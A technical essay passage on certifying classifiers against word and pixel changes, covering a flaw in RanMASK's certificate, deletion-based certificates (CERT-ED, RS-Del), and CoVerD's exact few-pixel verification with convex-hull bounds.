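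Every masked version has the same number of visible words, so a random set D has the same probability, Δ, of including at least one visible word from any version. Right and wrong votes are therefore equally likely to be affected, and the average β is exactly p. Because this match is a mathematical identity, it gives no information about the worst positions.

An invented example shows how the resulting certificate can be false. A positive review has 20 words, and each masked version shows four. The base classifier answers "positive" on all versions that show "love" (20% of the total) and on another 45% of the total, so p = 0.65. For one changed word, Δ = 0.2, and RanMASK calculates 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is enough for a certificate. But if the attacker replaces "love" and the classifier answers "negative" on all versions that show the new word, the positive share falls to 0.45 and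 the prediction changes.

For a text of 40 words with four visible, the two conditions require these vote shares:

| Changed words | Valid for any positions (β = 1) | RanMASK (β = p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 98.5% |

At this length, the shortcut adds about one word to the radius. On AG News, a collection of short news texts, Zeng and colleagues report a median of five words with 90% of the words hidden, so a valid median would probably be about four. On the film-review sentences of SST2, they report two words. The shortcut is especially risky on SST2 because, as they note, sentiment often depends on a few specific words, and an attacker would choose to change those. *MaskPure* (2024) uses the same approximation.

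A valid version is possible for short texts. For every set D, a program can count the right votes from versions of the text that show none of D's words, and use the smallest count. A 40-word text has 658,008 sets of five words, and the program can check them all using the same votes. The confidence intervals would have to be wider to hold for all the sets at once.

Even a valid certificate of this kind covers only replaced words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single inserted word voids it. Its method deletes each word with probability h and joins the remaining words, so the certificate covers any combination of r insertions, deletions and replacements. The certificate holds when the gap condition is met with Δ = 1 − hʳ. For replaced words alone, *RS-Del* (2023) proves that deletion gives a tighter bound than ablation for the same vote share and the same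 proportion of hidden words. The difference is small. For five changed words out of 40 and h = 0.9, at least 59.0% of the versions are unaffected under deletion, compared with 57.3% under ablation.

Huang and colleagues' spam filter has a median certified radius of six edits on e-mails averaging 228 words. Six is the largest radius that even a unanimous vote can certify at h = 0.9, so the formula limits the median more than the votes do. In tests with five published attacks, the filter still classified 94% to 95% of the e-mails correctly, while one of the attacks reduced an unprotected model's accuracy to 36%. But these attacks try to preserve the meaning of the text, and Huang and colleagues stopped each one after ten minutes, so the true radius could be well below what the results suggest.

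### Verifying an ordinary network directly

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents CoVerD, a program that analyses an ordinary network without using voting. If it finishes, it determines exactly whether any change to r pixels can alter the label.

Checking every set of four pixels in an MNIST image would take 1.6 × 10¹⁰ separate proofs, and checking every set of six would take 3.2 × 10¹⁴. CoVerD instead checks larger blocks of pixels. If the label stays the same whatever values the pixels in a block of 34 take, it also stays the same when any four of them change. CoVerD therefore needs enough blocks that every set of four pixels in the image falls within at least one. For example, seven blocks of three pixels can cover all 21 pairs that can be drawn from seven pixels.

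Larger blocks mean fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. In one run on an MNIST image and a six-layer fully connected network, CoVerD could choose between 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels and 137,561 blocks averaging 41. It estimated that proofs would succeed for 94% of the smaller blocks but only 66% of the larger ones, so it chose the smaller blocks. When a proof fails, CoVerD divides the block into smaller ones, and if a block of only four pixels still fails, it uses a slower exact method. This run needed 659,326 proofs and took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards, plus about a minute of planning.

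In the hardest tests, with five or six changed pixels, CoVerD finished 73% of cases within five hours each. It proved some MNIST images safe against six changed pixels within 42 minutes. On CIFAR-10, Shapira and colleagues tested a small convolutional network with three changed pixels, and each robust image required 5.8 million proofs on average.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later made the individual proofs more precise. They determined the *convex hull* of the permitted images, which is the smallest convex region containing them. Each pixel's change can be expressed as a fraction of the largest possible change in that direction. The hull consists of all images whose pixel values are in range and whose fractions add up to at most r.

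This gives a simple way to bound a neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which equals 3.95 for the original input. Changing each of the three inputs separately could lower the result by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively. If the attacker can change only two, the result is at least 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. A program that lets all three change computes a looser lower bound of −12. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's example network, the tighter bound also tightens the bounds on the network's output, which completes a proof that fails with the looser bound.

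The new bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests. The table compares the bounds, used without CoVerD's blocks, to exact results for the first 100 test images in each collection.

| Data and network | Classified correctly | Actually robust to one changed pixel | Proved robust by the bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
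| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The large MNIST network is about as robust as the others, but the bounds alone certify none of its images. Low certified accuracy can therefore be due more to a weak proof method than to the network's lack of robustness.

Exact verification does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged, but it is practical only for small networks and a few changed pixels. Ablation's guarantees fall further short of the classifier's actual robustness, but the method also works on ImageNet.

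### Verification for longer lists

CoVerD and the convex-hull bounds prove only that the top label stays the same. To prove label retention, a verifier would have to show that no permitted image gives k other labels scores at least as high as the true label's. CoVerD could use the same blocks, since a label that stays in the top k when a whole block can change also stays there when only part of the block can. For each block, it would have to prove that the true label stays in the top k instead of proving that the top label stays the same.

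One option is to count the labels that could individually overtake the true one and require fewer than k. As with patches, this is too strict if different labels need different attacks. A better test would add up the leads of k rivals over the true label. If that sum is negative for every permitted image, the k rivals can't all be ahead at once. The sum is a linear function of the network's outputs, so existing bounds apply to it. For k = 3, ten labels give only 84 groups of rivals to check, but ImageNet's 1,000 labels give about 166 million. The rivals' scores also aren't shares of a fixed number of votes, so a single changed pixel could raise them all at once.
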